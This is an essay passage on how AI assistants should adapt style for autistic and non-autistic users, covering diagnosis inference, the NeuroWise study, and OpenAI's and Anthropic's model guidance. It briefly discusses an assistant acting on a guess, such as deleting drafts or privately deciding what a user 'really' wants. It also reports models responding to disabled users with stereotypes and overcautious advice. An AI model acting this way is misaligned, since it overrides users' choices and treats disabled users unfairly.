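Adaptation is dangerous when an assistant bases it on a guess about what kind of person the user is. Suppose 2% of users are autistic, and 60% of them write tersely compared with 30% of everyone else. Then only about 4% of terse writers are autistic. An assistant that inferred autism from terse messages would be wrong about the other 96% and would store a guess about a medical diagnosis for all of them.

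Disclosure removes the guesswork, but models can still respond with stereotypes, as they did when they gave cautious advice to users who disclosed autism. Park and colleagues cite similar findings about disability in general. In several studies, language models rated a sentence as more negative or toxic when it mentioned a disability. In another, ChatGPT added overly positive remarks to a résumé that mentioned disability, while subtly playing down the candidate's experience. Disclosure is also a burden if some users must reveal a diagnosis to get replies they can follow while others get them automatically.

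Written instructions avoid most of these problems because they don't have to mention a diagnosis. But the user still has to explain what they need, so the default determines who has to explain.

Another worry is that people will lose touch with other people's norms if chatbots always talk to them the way they prefer. Park and colleagues cite research on a chatbot meant to encourage balanced conversations between neurodivergent and non-autistic peers. Its designers warned that such a tool might replace human relationships. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec in October 2025 to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant, though this concerns closeness more than conversational style.

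The worry about unfamiliar norms seems weaker for autistic users because, if Milton is right, many of them deal with non-autistic expectations every day, whatever their assistant does. It may apply more to a non-autistic user whose assistant is never blunt, because that person gets less practice hearing directness as anything other than rudeness. An assistant can also write plainly to its user while explaining how other people might phrase the same thing.

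### Adjustment on both sides

Researchers who accept the double empathy problem often argue that autistic and non-autistic people should both adjust. If misunderstandings come from a mismatch between the two groups, training only autistic people puts all the work on one side. In *NeuroWise*, Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) tried coaching non-autistic people instead. Their 30 participants chatted with Alex, an autistic character played by GPT-4o-mini. In the scenario, Alex always has pizza on Fridays, but the participant has come home with strong-smelling Thai food.

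Half the participants received coaching that estimated Alex's stress, explained what Alex might be experiencing and suggested what to write. The others chatted without it. Before and after the chat, everyone rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7, including one that most communication problems would go away if autistic people followed typical social rules. Average agreement fell by 0.63 points with coaching and rose by 0.30 without it. Coached participants also finished in fewer turns, with a median of 8 compared with 11.

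The study suggests that explanations can change whom people blame, at least right after one conversation. But it used GPT-4o-mini, which Park and colleagues found portrays autistic people as socially dependent, so participants may have learned to accommodate a stereotype. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs autistic collaborators, and they suggest building tools that help autistic and non-autistic people interpret each other.

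Expecting both sides to adjust makes more sense between two people than between a person and a product. Someone who has spent years masking has good reason not to adapt to one more conversation partner, while a developer can change an assistant's wording without asking anyone to mask. It would therefore be fair for the developer to do most of the adjusting.

The user can still contribute by correcting mistakes if the assistant states its interpretation. It might reply, "I took this as a request and moved twelve drafts to the trash. You can restore them." A user who was only asking can then say so. If the assistant adapted silently, the user couldn't reject the assumption because they would never see it. Park and colleagues also want developers to build the double empathy problem into language models. An assistant designed this way could explain "Yes, I checked" to a frustrated colleague and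 suggest asking directly for the number of tickets.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company's models need to go beyond "interpreting the specific instructions they receive." A passage quoted by Mowshowitz warns against both a model that "follows instructions only literally" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." OpenAI wants the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked but leave the decision to the user.

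This seems to rule out responding to "Can you delete the old drafts?" with either a bare "Yes" or a deletion based on a guess. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A message that is 80% likely to be a request is probably a difficult case.

OpenAI's approach comes closest to adapting conversational style to each user. Mowshowitz reports that the weakest rules in the Spec, called guidelines, are defaults that context alone can override, while stronger user-level principles require an explicit override from the user. OpenAI also wants its models to adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request.

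Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally." Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving just one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want major changes to its content, so making them would be too liberal. They want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also list asking more questions than necessary during simple tasks as a fault.

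Anthropic's position on literalness is closest to one default for most people. Claude looks for the most plausible meaning, which, without other clues, depends on what people usually mean. A user who wanted exactly one word for "happy" would have to say so. Anthropic is closer to the plain default on candor, since Askell and colleagues want Claude to speak frankly and to be honest even when people don't want to hear it. They also want Claude to respect users' right to make their own decisions about their lives and work, so a user who disagrees with its advice can still have the task done their way.

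In Coyne's terms, both companies mainly treat the default as theirs to set. OpenAI used public input when it revised the Spec in September 2025, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is now asking where people disagree with the new version. These comments are evidence of what the public wants, but they give the public no authority, because OpenAI still decides what to change. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.
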